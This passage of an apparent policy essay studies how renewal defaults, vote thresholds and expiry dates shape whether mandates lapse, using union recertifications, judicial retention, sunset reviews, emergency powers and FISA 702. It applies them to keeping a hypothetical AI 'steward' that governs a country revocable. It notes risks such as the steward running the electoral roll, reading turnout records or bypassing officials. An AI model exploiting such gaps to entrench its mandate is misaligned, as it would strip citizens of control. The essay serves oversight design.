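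The same caution could affect the first vote on a steward. People who expect a mandate to continue because nobody acts to end it may refuse to grant it, even if they would welcome a trial. Dziuda and Loeper's middle voter, who hardly ever agrees to something hard to undo, behaves in the same way, and the newspaper experiment shows that ordinary people are similarly cautious with a few euros at stake. The comparison is limited because a reader can ignore an offer they distrust, but a citizen may be outvoted and have to live under a steward they distrust.

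In "Selling Subscriptions" (2023), Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment-card records for ten popular services to study what subscribers do when they have to decide whether to continue. When a customer's bank replaces a card, for instance because the old one has expired, the subscription stops unless the customer enters the new details, so the default temporarily switches from continuing to lapsing. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. Einav and his colleagues estimated that inattentive customers raised the sellers' revenue by between 14 percent and more than 200 percent, depending on the service.

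Many customers had therefore been paying for a service they would not have chosen again. Renewing a steward out of inertia would be similar. Some of the jump may come from the opposite mistake, since a few customers presumably liked the service but never entered the new number. They could quickly sign up again, but a country that let its steward's authority lapse by oversight might find the mistake harder to correct.

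### The wording of the ballot

In a renewal vote, people decide whether to allow something, and in a revocation vote, they decide whether to stop it. The American pollster Donald Rugg showed in 1941 how much this difference can affect the answers. He asked one sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should forbid them. Of those who gave an opinion, 75 percent would not allow the speeches but only 54 percent would forbid them. Not allowing a speech has the same effect as forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and fewer people agreed to it.

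If the same reluctance applied to a steward, more people would decline to renew its mandate than would vote to revoke it. The wording would then counteract people's attachment to the steward if the mandate lapsed by default, and reinforce it if the mandate continued by default. However, Rugg's respondents were giving opinions to an interviewer and had no reason to think hard about their answers.

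Experiments with ballot measures suggest that wording also affects votes, at least among people who know little else about the measure. In "Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording" (2017), Michael Barber and colleagues found that slightly rewording a measure to stress the existing law changed how many people supported it. Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan (2015) also found that ballot language could shift votes, but the effect largely disappeared once people had seen some campaign information. A steward's renewal would probably be the most heavily publicized vote in a country's history, so the wording might matter less than in a vote on a water bond. It would matter more by the fifth renewal if there were little campaigning by then.

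Careful wording takes little effort in any case. In 2015 the British government proposed a yes-or-no referendum question on whether the United Kingdom should remain a member of the European Union. The Electoral Commission, which tests referendum questions on members of the public, advised naming both outcomes in the question, and the 2016 ballot paper offered "remain" and "leave". A ballot on a steward could likewise ask whether the steward should govern for another ten years or elected people should take over, and print both answers in full.

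None of these experiments asked people to decide, as citizens, whether to keep a ruler. One voter among millions almost never changes the result, and so has less reason to examine a habit than a subscriber who can save money by doing so. But a campaign presents arguments to people who would never look up the terms of a subscription. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and votes on real office-holders are better evidence on that question than laboratory experiments.

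### The reversal test

"The Reversal Test" (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect status-quo bias in an argument without an experiment. The paper discusses whether to raise human intelligence by technical means. Many people think that raising it would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too. Both opinions can be right only if the present level is about the best one, and Bostrom and Ord hold that anyone who believes this owes an explanation. If a person has none, there is reason to suspect that they simply prefer what exists.

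Suppose a steward's authority stands at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a voter opposes moving it to either 4 or 6. The voter may have a good reason, for instance that parliament has adjusted the level at every renewal and found that 5 works best. But if 5 was a hurried compromise in the first mandate, it would be odd if it happened to be the best level.

A simple choice between renewal and lapse does not offer two directions to compare, but voters can ask whether they would bring this steward in on these terms if people governed today, and governed tolerably. Anyone who would renew the steward but not install it needs a reason for the difference. The harm of the changeover can be such a reason, so a citizen who prefers human government but fears blackouts during the transition can vote for renewal without being biased.

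Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with that kind of reply. It might apply to a steward as follows.

1. People take 40 percent of a country's major decisions and the steward takes the rest. Most voters think that it would be a mistake to move the figure either way.
2. A wave of illness among officials threatens to cut the human share to 30 percent. Parliament trains replacements to keep it at 40, and voters approve.
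3. The sick officials recover, and with the replacements still in post, people could now handle 50 percent.
4. Parliament asks whether it should dismiss the replacements to bring the share back to 40.

If voters would rather keep the replacements, they have some reason to think that 50 percent would have been better from the start and that their attachment to 40 was bias. This is not conclusive, because the country will already have paid for the training, and someone might sensibly want its benefits without having wanted to pay for it. Those voters would have to argue that the training cost too much, which parliament could check against a budget.

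The test's reliability depends on how honestly people answer it, and it cannot show which level of authority is right. It is most useful to an auditor or a citizens' panel that has to judge the case for renewal before a vote. If the steward's supporters can defend renewal only by pointing to the danger of a changeover, their argument supports another term, but it also supports spending part of that term on making a changeover less dangerous. A panel could ask to see the plans for doing so.

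## Natural experiments with renewal votes

In 2011 Wisconsin switched most of its public-sector unions from default continuation to default lapse. Until then, a union that had won the right to bargain for a group of workers, called a bargaining unit, kept that right indefinitely. Under a law known as Act 10, the right ends every year unless 51 percent of all the workers in the unit vote to renew it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Iowa and Florida later made related changes. These elections are closer to a vote on a steward than the laboratory experiment in which students chose between investments, because the workers were deciding together whether somebody should go on acting for them.

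### Wisconsin's annual union votes

*Selection and Performance in Teachers' Unions* (Foy, 2025) tracked teachers' unions in 412 Wisconsin school districts. In 160 of them the union kept its bargaining rights throughout, in 205 it lost them for good, and in 47 it lost them and later won them back. In 89 districts the union never held a vote and its rights ended when its last contract ran out, whereas the old default would have kept all 89 unions in place.

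The change in default does not explain all of those lapses, because Act 10 also made the rights less valuable. Unions could now bargain only over base pay, and only for rises up to the rate of inflation. Workers no longer had to pay fees to a union that represented them. Some local unions may have decided that the remaining rights did not justify a campaign every year.

When a union did hold a vote, it usually won easily, most often with about 75 percent of all workers in favour. Losses also became rarer. In *Democracy in the Workplace*, a report for an advocacy group that supported Act 10 in court, Flanders and Tunney (2021) counted 540 renewal votes in 2014, of which unions lost 14.6 percent, and 369 in 2018, of which they lost 2.2 percent. Flanders and Tunney think losses fell because the least popular unions had already gone.

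A renewal rate can look high because the doubtful cases never reach a vote. *Many Wisconsin public school unions vote to recertify* (Wisconsin Radio Network, 2014) reports that in November 2014, 97 percent of the local branches of the state's largest teachers' union that sought renewal got it. But almost half of the union's branches had not held a vote, so only a little over half of all its branches kept their rights that year. Judged by the votes alone, default lapse would have seemed to change almost nothing.

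The records also help to separate the effect of the default from the effect of the threshold. The Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission's *Votes Cast as of 12:00PM April 28 in Annual Certification Election* (2026) lists 70 units, and the unions in 68 of them reached 51 percent. Across all 70, about 2,900 workers voted yes, 37 voted no and more than 1,200 did not vote. Both losses happened because workers did not vote. In the city of Schofield, two of four workers voted yes and nobody voted no. In the town of Bennett, neither of the two workers voted.

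Schofield's union lost because of the threshold. With the same votes, it would have survived if renewal had needed only a majority of the votes cast. Bennett's lost because of the default. With the same votes, it would have survived too if the unions' rights had continued unless a majority voted to revoke them. Larger units can lose in the same way as Schofield's. In the Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission's 2025 tally, highway workers in Outagamie County voted 28 to 0 for their union, which fell short because the unit had 74 workers.

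The comparison probably understates opposition, because opponents had no reason to vote. Foy found that in the median district 99 percent of the votes cast were in favour. This near-unanimity weakens the secrecy of the ballot, because Wisconsin keeps each worker's choice secret but treats the list of people who voted as a public record. Foy could therefore use the list as a measure of who supported the union. If renewing a steward's mandate needed a majority of the whole electorate, opponents of renewal would have the same reason to stay at home, and anyone with the turnout records, which the steward might well keep, could guess who they were. Requiring a majority of the votes cast, with a minimum number of votes in favour, would give opponents a reason to vote, and the secret ballot would then hide their choice.

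### Lapse by mistake

Some unions lost their rights even though their members wanted to keep them. In 2014 two Wisconsin unions filed for their annual vote an hour after the deadline, and the state's labor commission ended their rights. According to a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Rules Labor Commission Can Decertify Public Unions*, the state's highest court held that the commission could enforce its deadline. A union that files on time gets a small holdover, because a rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature lets it keep its rights if the count runs late.

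Flanders and Tunney found that about 15 percent of the unions that had lost their rights later tried to regain them, and about 93 percent of those succeeded. Turnout in the votes these unions had lost averaged 26 percent, compared with 38 percent for the unions that never tried again. Many of the returning unions had presumably lost because supporters didn't vote. However, unions that expected to lose again had no reason to try, so the 93 percent success rate is weak evidence of how many lapses were mistakes.

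A union can survive such a mistake. It still exists as an association, its members keep their jobs, and the employer sets their pay in the meantime. Lapse did not visibly harm the schools either. Flanders and Tunney found no clear relationship between lapse and test scores, and Foy found that scores rose by about 7 percent of a standard deviation within five years. Foy attributes the rise to teachers working better once they no longer expected a union to protect them, which is plausible but rests partly on a survey. Losing a steward by mistake could be far more harmful, so a country that adopted Wisconsin's rule would need a better remedy than trying again the next year.

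### Iowa and Florida

Iowa used to hold a vote on a public-sector union only if a member petitioned for one. According to the Newton Daily News article *Members of 13 bargaining units vote to keep union ties* (2017), a law passed that year required a vote before every new contract. A union stays certified only if more than half of all the workers in its unit vote for it.

In the largest early round, in October 2017, 436 units kept their unions and 32 did not. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported 28,448 votes in favour and 624 against, among 33,252 workers. The state teachers' union had organized hard and won 216 of its 220 votes. Its president told LaborPress that the four losing branches were 15 votes short in total, though each had won more yes votes than no votes. In one rural district the vote was 23 to 11 among 49 teachers, but the union needed 25 yes votes. Nurses at a Des Moines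 hospital voted 74 to 27 for their union, according to the Associated Press (2017), but the union needed yes votes from 99 of the 197 eligible workers.

The threshold decided the outcome in all five of those units. In other units, nobody tried to save the union. The Iowa Employment Appeal Board's *2024 Fall Recertification Election Debrief* (2025) reports that 262 of 296 units renewed and 24 did not, and it does not account for the other ten. At least eight of the losing unions received more votes for them than against, and at least six received no votes at all. Only a few were clearly unwanted, such as one in the city of Altoona that lost by 26 votes to none.

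Other unions never reached a ballot. Eight lapsed because nobody paid the election fee. In another five units the employer failed to send the state a list of voters, and the state renewed the unions automatically. Otherwise, any employer could have got rid of a union by withholding the list. A steward's mandate would need a similar provision that depends on who caused the failure. If parliament failed to print the ballot papers, the mandate could continue for a few weeks. But if the steward ran the electoral roll and the roll was unusable on the day, an extension would reward the steward for its own failure.

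Iowa also kept the older route to removing a union, in which the Iowa Employment Appeal Board holds a vote if 30 percent of the unit sign statements asking for one. Unions there face both scheduled votes and votes that a minority can demand.

A Florida public-sector union used to keep its rights, however few members it had, until the workers voted it out or it gave up those rights, according to the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips in *Florida Increases Public Sector Union Transparency and Accountability with New Legislation*. Since 2023, most of these unions have had to ask for a vote every year if fewer than 60 percent of the workers they represent pay dues. A union that does not ask loses its rights. Orlando Weekly reported, from state records, that more than 69,000 public employees had lost their union.

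Paying dues is a poor measure of support. In the Wisconsin districts that held votes, Foy estimated that 52 percent of teachers paid dues while 77 percent voted, nearly always in favour. But a dues test gives a union a reason to recruit. The main teachers' union in Miami raised the share of teachers paying dues from 42 to 52 percent in a year and a half after an earlier version of the law, according to the Miami Herald.

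Florida changed the vote again in a law that took effect on 1 July 2026. According to a Florida Senate analysis, at least half the unit must vote, and at least half of those voting must vote yes. In a unit of 100 workers, a union would lose with 49 votes in favour and none against. A single no vote would save it, because turnout would reach 50. A result of 25 to 25 would also save it. Opponents in the minority therefore do best not to vote, as under any quorum.

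### The law that never had to be renewed

Act 10 requires unions to win a vote every year, but the law has no expiry date and has stayed in force for 15 years. A judge found it unconstitutional in December 2024 but suspended the ruling almost at once, and an appeals court overturned the ruling in July 2026. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Will Hear Act 10 Lawsuit* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's highest court, which has a liberal majority, agreed on 11 November to take the case. The unions' first brief is due on 11 December, according to *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Unions' Collective Bargaining Rights Lawsuit*, a press release from the teachers' union WEAC.

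Opponents of Act 10 needed both houses of the legislature and the governor to repeal it, and Democrats won all three in November 2026 for the first time since the law passed. Jefferson described this obstacle in 1789. If the law had needed renewal every few years, either house or the governor could have ended it by refusing to renew it.

United Faculty of Florida (2024), a professors' union, and other plaintiffs also sued, asking a judge to strike down some provisions of Florida's 2023 law and restore the rights of any plaintiff that had lost them because of those provisions.

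### Votes on keeping judges

Judges are closer to a steward than unions are, because they exercise public power over people who did not choose them. Japan's voters review each Supreme Court justice at the first general election after the appointment, and again after ten years. Voters put a cross on the ballot beside any justice they want to remove, and a blank counts as a vote to keep. No justice has ever been removed this way. The highest share of crosses was about 15 percent, against Takeso Shimoda in 1972.

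The 85 percent who left Shimoda's name blank included people who approved of him and people who had never heard of him, and Japan counts both as votes to keep the justice. If, for example, 15 percent marked a cross, 25 percent approved and 60 percent had no opinion, he would have won 25 to 15 among voters with an opinion but lost under a rule requiring approval on half of all ballots.

Many American states ask voters whether a judge should stay for another term, with no rival candidate. Usually, the judge leaves unless a majority of those who answer the question vote yes. The political scientist Larry Aspin counted 6,306 of these votes in ten states between 1964 and 2006. Judges lost 56 of them, fewer than one in a hundred.

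So two opposite defaults have both kept almost every judge, but the comparison needs caution. If Japanese justices lost as often as American judges, 150 reviews would produce one or two removals on average, and none about a quarter of the time. Japan has held more than 150 reviews, but not enough for its record of no removals to prove much. The systems also differ in ways unrelated to the default. Japanese justices usually take office in their sixties and must retire at 70, so voters have little time to grow tired of them. American judges who expect to lose can retire before the vote, just as weak unions in Wisconsin gave up without one.

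The effect of the threshold is easier to see, because Illinois requires 60 percent of the vote while most states require a simple majority. About half of the 56 defeats in Aspin's count were in Illinois. In 2020 Thomas Kilbride, a justice of the state's Supreme Court, lost his seat with about 56 percent of the vote, which would have been enough to keep it in most states.

Organized campaigns can also remove judges. California's voters removed three Supreme Court justices in 1986 after a campaign about the death penalty, and Iowa's removed three in 2010 after the court had allowed same-sex marriage. People who had voted yes out of habit changed their votes when a campaign gave them a reason to. A vote on a steward would get at least as much attention, so the average for obscure trial judges probably overstates a steward's chances of renewal. But a governor can replace a judge within months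 from a large supply of lawyers, while a steward might have no replacement.

### Votes on rewriting a constitution

Fourteen American states have roughly the system Jefferson later proposed, a compulsory review every 19 or 20 years. Their constitutions require a vote every 10, 16 or 20 years on whether to call a convention to revise them. If voters say no, the constitution stays as it is. Michigan's voters faced the question in 1978, 1994, 2010 and November 2026. In 2010 about two thirds voted no.

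No automatic ballot question has led to a state constitutional convention since Rhode Island's in 1984. The votes are held on a fixed schedule, so inertia in calling them cannot be the cause. Most results were also too lopsided for the threshold to be the cause. In New York in 2017, for example, more than 80 percent voted no. Status-quo bias may have contributed, but voters also had good reasons to refuse. A convention could change anything, nobody knew what it would propose, and legislatures could already amend the constitution one article at a time.

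In a few cases, the result depended on how officials counted blanks. In Hawaii in 1996, about 164,000 people voted for a convention and 160,000 against, while some 45,000 left the question blank. The state's Supreme Court held that blanks counted toward the total, so the yes votes fell short of a majority. In Maryland in 2010, about 54 percent of those who answered the question wanted a convention, but the constitution required a majority of everyone who voted in the election. In both states, blanks had the same effect as votes against, so the existing constitution stayed in place.

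Even when a constitution requires a periodic vote, holding it and acting on the result can depend on politicians. Iowa's voters approved a constitutional convention in 1920, but the legislature never called it. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote on whether to hold a convention at least every 20 years, but the legislature last put the question on the ballot in 1970. A vote on renewing a steward's mandate would be just as vulnerable if parliament had to pass a law to hold it. If the steward's authority lapsed by default, its supporters would at least have a reason to make sure the vote took place.

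The form of the question also matters. Voters who are asked whether to call a convention must choose between a constitution they know and one that hasn't been written. A ballot that asked whether to begin designing a replacement for the steward would have the same weakness. Voters could make a better choice if the plan for governing without the steward were finished before the vote.

### Agencies that close unless the legislature saves them

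Since 1977, Texas law has made lapse the default for most state agencies. Each has an expiry date, usually 12 years away, and closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Before that date, the Sunset Advisory Commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews the agency and recommends whether to keep, change, merge or abolish it. By the commission's count, lawmakers have abolished about 40 agencies and merged or moved about 50 more. They have kept roughly four fifths of those reviewed, often with changes to their powers.

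This survival rate is much lower than the judges'. One likely cause is the default, since an agency that nobody defends disappears. The commission matters too, because it gives legislators a detailed study and the option of correcting an agency rather than only keeping or abolishing it. Many of the abolished bodies were also small, and closing them inconvenienced few people.

In Texas, whoever can block the renewal of an essential agency gains power. The 2017 regular session ended without a bill to extend several agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, although nobody involved wanted the licensing to stop. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, had used the extension as leverage to get a special session on other matters, including a bill to restrict which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session,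 and lawmakers extended the agencies, but the bathroom bill failed.

Texas also has a limited holdover, which normally lets an abolished agency stay open for another year to finish its business. A year might be long enough to hand back a budget if officials had prepared. The extra year would do little to reduce the leverage, though, because the threat of losing the steward for good would remain.

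### What a renewal rate implies about time in office

Suppose that a steward wins renewal with the same probability q every time, whatever happened before. Its average number of terms, S, is then one certain term plus a chance q of starting again from the same position, so S = 1 + qS, which gives

S = 1 / (1 − q)

A steward with a 99 percent chance of renewal at each vote serves an average of 100 terms, and one with a 90 percent chance serves 10. If each term lasts ten years, that is 1,000 years against 100. A few very long tenures raise these averages, so the first steward has an even chance of being gone after 69 terms and the second after 7. Over the first 50 years, which would include five votes, the chance of removal is about 5 percent for the first steward and 41 percent for the second.

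The table applies the formula to the records, treating every decision as alike.

| Body | If nobody acts | Share kept at each decision | Average number of terms this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin unions, April 2026 | rights end | 97 percent | 35, of one year |
| Iowa unions, October 2017 | rights end | 93 percent | 15, of one contract |
| American judges, 1964–2006 | judge leaves | 99 percent | 113 |
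| Texas agencies since 1977 | agency closes | about 80 percent | about 5, of 12 years |

The chance of renewal is not the same at every vote, as Wisconsin's falling loss rate shows. If half of all stewards had a 99 percent chance of renewal at each vote and the other half had an 81 percent chance, the first round would renew 90 percent of them, and an observer might predict an average of ten terms. The true average would be about 53, because the more popular half would last 100 terms on average. The first renewal rate is therefore a poor guide to how long the survivors will stay, and it underestimates their stay, which is the error that matters most to people who worry about permanent rule.

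A shorter term helps little if people vote from habit. By the same formula, a steward with a 99 percent chance of renewal at every vote would last 100 years on average under annual votes, longer than most human lifetimes. Shortening the term reduces average tenure only in proportion, and people who had to vote every year might pay less attention each time.

Most judges who face retention votes leave through retirement or death long before voters would have removed them. A weak retention vote is acceptable for judges because age limits their tenure anyway. An AI steward would not retire, so without a term limit, the vote would be the only regular way it could lose office.

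## Renewal records of emergency and security powers

Legislators often attach expiry dates to emergency and security powers for fear that they will become permanent. Like a steward but unlike a judge, whoever holds these powers can argue that a lapse would cause deaths.

### A yearly lapse that one person can prevent

Until the 1970s, a national emergency in the United States continued by default. Little recounts for the History website that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in effect, one declared by Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, one by Harry Truman and two by Richard Nixon. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which made later emergencies lapse by default.

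1. The president declares an emergency and names the laws whose emergency powers the government will use.
2. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress.
3. Every six months, each house should meet to consider whether to vote on ending it.
4. Any member can propose a resolution to end it. A committee then has 15 days to send the resolution to the floor, and a vote should follow within three days.
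5. The president can veto a resolution that both houses pass, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each house.

The oldest US national emergency still in effect dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), it was most recently continued in November 2025, by the forty-sixth notice in a row. Carter declared a second Iranian emergency in April 1980. An order of January 1981 revoked its prohibitions but left the emergency in effect.

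The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the current total at 48, and other counts are a few higher or lower. The United States had four emergencies in force after 40 years in which they continued by default, and it has about 48 after 50 years in which they have lapsed unless renewed. The new default probably did not cause the increase. A 1977 law lets presidents impose economic sanctions only during a declared emergency, so most of the 48 are sanctions programmes that would once have needed no declaration. The expiry date has removed emergencies that presidents no longer wanted, such as the one for swine flu, which Barack Obama let lapse in 2010, but it has not removed any that a president wanted to keep.

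The 1976 Act let Congress end an emergency by simple majorities of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure and presenting it to the president. Congress rewrote the emergency rules in 1985 to comply, so the president can now veto a measure ending an emergency, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. The president kept the power to declare and renew emergencies, and can keep one in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 members of the House. A steward's mandate could guard against a similar unplanned change with a clause that ends the mandate if a court strikes down the people's power to revoke it.

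In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, but it could not override his veto. The resolution passed the House by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed. Congress has ended one emergency by resolution, the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, and Joe Biden signed that resolution.

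Even the guaranteed vote on ending an emergency turned out to depend on the majority. In March 2025 House Republicans passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico, so the 15-day clock never ran. If a mandate gives a minority the right to force a vote on a steward, parliament should not be able to suspend that right through its ordinary timetable.

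Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that Trump has used emergency powers more than any predecessor and that Congress and the courts must rein him in. He recalls Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". The best-known remedy is a bill that Senator Mike Lee proposed in 2019. Under it, an emergency would end after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and they would have to renew their approval every year.

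Lee's bill and the present Act both use default lapse, but they differ in who has to act. Today a president can continue an emergency by giving notice, and opponents need two thirds of both houses to override the notice. Under the bill, the president would need a majority of both houses, and opponents could end the emergency by winning a vote in either. If a steward, or a minister who relied on its advice, could extend the steward's mandate by filing a notice, default lapse would protect people little better than default continuation.

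### A legislature that always votes yes

Extending El Salvador's state of exception requires the kind of approval that the American reformers want, but at a higher threshold. The constitution limits a suspension of rights to 30 days, and at least two thirds of the deputies must vote to extend it. The assembly first approved the current state of exception on 27 March 2022, after a wave of gang killings. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports the 57th extension, which runs from 27 November to 27 December 2026.

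If each vote had independently carried a 5 percent risk of failure, the chance of 57 successes in a row would have been about one in 19. But the votes are not independent, since mostly the same deputies consider much the same facts each month, and voting more often did not add scrutiny.

The threshold has no effect because the president's side far exceeds it. According to News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026), 57 deputies voted for the extension in September. The assembly has 60 seats, so even the 80 percent that Ackerman wanted for long emergencies would have required only 48 votes. Nayib Bukele's party won 54 seats in 2024 with about 70 percent of the vote, after the previous assembly had cut the number of seats from 84. A supermajority rule does not protect a minority if the majority can redesign the body that votes. Bukele's supporters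 had also replaced the judges of the constitutional court in 2021.

Supporters of El Salvador's state of exception can point to a fall in homicides. News Millenium reports 1,212 days without a homicide since the measure began, and a murder rate of 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015. By official figures the rate was below 2 in 2024, although it had already fallen to about 18 in 2021, before the emergency. Bukele is also very popular, so most Salvadorans may want the renewals. But La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) reports more than 93,000 arrests, and human rights groups say that many of the people arrested had no connection to a gang.

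Killings were the reason for declaring the emergency in 2022, and their absence is now the reason for renewing it, so it is hard to imagine a last renewal. A steward's supporters could likewise argue for renewal after a good decade because it governs well, or after a bad one because people need it. Before each term, parliament could write down which results would count against renewal.

### An army that Parliament has to keep renewing

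In 1689 the English Bill of Rights made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The same year Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which let officers court-martial soldiers for mutiny and desertion. It expired after about seven months. Parliament then passed a new one nearly every year until 1879, though it let the power lapse for about four years from 1698, when the country was at peace.

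The army became permanent despite the Mutiny Act's expiry date, but no government could keep it disciplined for long without calling Parliament, and members used the date as leverage. In early 1784 a House of Commons hostile to William Pitt's new ministry postponed the Mutiny Bill so that he could not safely dissolve Parliament and call an election. He waited until the hostile majority had dwindled, and the bill passed.

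Today's Armed Forces Act works in much the same way at a slower pace. Parliament passes a new Act about every five years, and in between, both houses must approve an order each year to continue it. Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* describes the five-yearly bill as Parliament's consent for the country to maintain armed forces. The last renewal, in 2021, lets the present law run no later than the end of 2026, so Parliament needed another Act this year. While the new bill was going through Parliament, the House of Lords defeated the government over the standard of military housing. Because ministers needed the bill, they had to answer a complaint about soldiers' homes that they might otherwise have ignored.

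If the Act expired, British regiments would still exist and soldiers would still owe allegiance to the king, but commanders would lose the power to punish disobedience. A steward's mandate could lapse similarly, leaving officials free to ignore its orders while the people and equipment stayed in place. But the British rule relies on soldiers noticing that nobody can punish them. If a steward sent its instructions straight to machines, its authority could expire without anyone refusing an order.

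### A surveillance power that lapsed in June 2026

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The collected data includes the targets' communications with Americans, and critics want the FBI to get a warrant before searching it for Americans. Congress set an expiry date when it created the power in 2008 and each time it renewed it, and in 2026 the renewal failed.

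Renewal failed after the power had nearly lapsed several times. The FISA power was due to expire on 20 April. Republican defections defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one, and Congress extended the power by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, but the Senate would not take it up. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, objected to the ban on a central bank digital currency that some House Republicans wanted in the bill. The House then agreed to another 45 days by 261 votes to 111, according to the Washington Times (2026).

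By early June a three-year deal with moderate reforms seemed possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for using his post against the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the power while Pulte might control it (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). A procedural vote failed in the Senate by 47 to 52 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218, short of a majority and of the two thirds it needed under an expedited procedure (Washington Examiner, *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power*, 2026). The power ended the next day.

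The power would almost certainly have survived if it had continued by default until repealed, because most members of the House had voted for some version of it six weeks earlier and a repeal would have faced a presidential veto. The expiry date gave the opposition a say over who would control the power. Trump announced a different permanent nominee on the day of the House vote, too late to save the power. A steward's renewal might also depend on who controls it, since voters could approve of the steward and still refuse to renew it because they distrusted the ministry that supervised it.

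The programme continued almost unchanged when the law lapsed. A secret court approves its rules for a year at a time and had done so in March. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders stay valid until they expire, the court keeps its oversight, and companies keep their protection from lawsuits. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

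This holdover is well made because Congress wrote it in advance and limited its length, and the agency that benefits cannot extend it without a new law. A steward's mandate could copy it by letting existing orders run for some months after a lapse while forbidding new ones. Its weakness is that reducing the immediate effects of a lapse makes it easier for lawmakers to do nothing. Members of Congress left Washington the day before the expiry. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told McDaniel that the lapse was not a horrific risk, but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero.

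On 6 June the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees had already asked the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to have the agencies draft an executive order authorizing surveillance, if necessary, to fill the gap left by the lapse. An expiry date would do little to limit the executive if it could restore the expired power by decree.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the Section 702 power. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the new Congress sits in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of the power, said the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups objected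 to adding the renewal without a proper debate and vote. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. A steward's mandate could prevent this by requiring a separate bill for renewal and setting the expiry date a few months after a new parliament takes its seats.

### Authority that lapses only on paper

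Other American programmes have lost their legal authorization and carried on for decades. Congress normally passes one law that authorizes spending on a programme, often for a few years, and another each year that provides the money. House rules forbid funding programmes without a current authorization, but the House often waives this restriction. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, found that Congress had provided 516 billion dollars for 2024 to activities whose authorizations had expired. About 320 billion of that went to activities whose authorizations had expired more than ten years earlier. The largest was veterans' health care, which received roughly 120 billion and whose authorization expired in 1998.

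The expiry date on the veterans' health care programme was supposed to make Congress review it, but neither the programme nor legislators faced any consequences when Congress failed to do so. Ending the programme automatically at that date would have been a disaster for patients, and nobody proposes closing veterans' hospitals. When annual funding lapses, however, much government work does stop, and Congress usually acts within weeks.

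A steward's authority could likewise continue in practice after its mandate lapsed if ministries kept following its instructions and parliament kept funding its data centres. The law could end funding for carrying out the steward's decisions when the mandate expires. Payments to hospitals and pensioners should not depend on the same date, or legislators will learn to waive the deadline.

### What legislators know and what they can change

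The quality of a renewal also depends on whether legislators know how the power has been working. The clearest evidence comes from Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress extended in 2010 and 2011 while the government was secretly using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The justice department had prepared a description of the programme for members of Congress, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share it with the full House. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, made the programme public in 2013. At the next expiry date, in 2015, Congress let the power lapse for a day and then restored it without the bulk collection. It lapsed again in 2020, and Congress has not restored it.

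The default was the same in 2011 and 2015, but by 2015 voters and most legislators knew about the programme. Although the leak mattered more than the expiry date, public anger became a new law within two years because the expiry date forced Congress to vote.

A renewal can also produce information for the next one. When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it ordered the justice department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of demands for records issued without a court order. A year later, the audit found widespread misuse. The FBI now also publishes how often it searches Section 702 data for Americans. The number fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, testified that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. In April, two senators who lead the intelligence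 committee asked the government to publish the court's latest order within 15 days, but it remains secret. A parliament deciding on a steward would also have trouble checking its figures if they came only from the steward.

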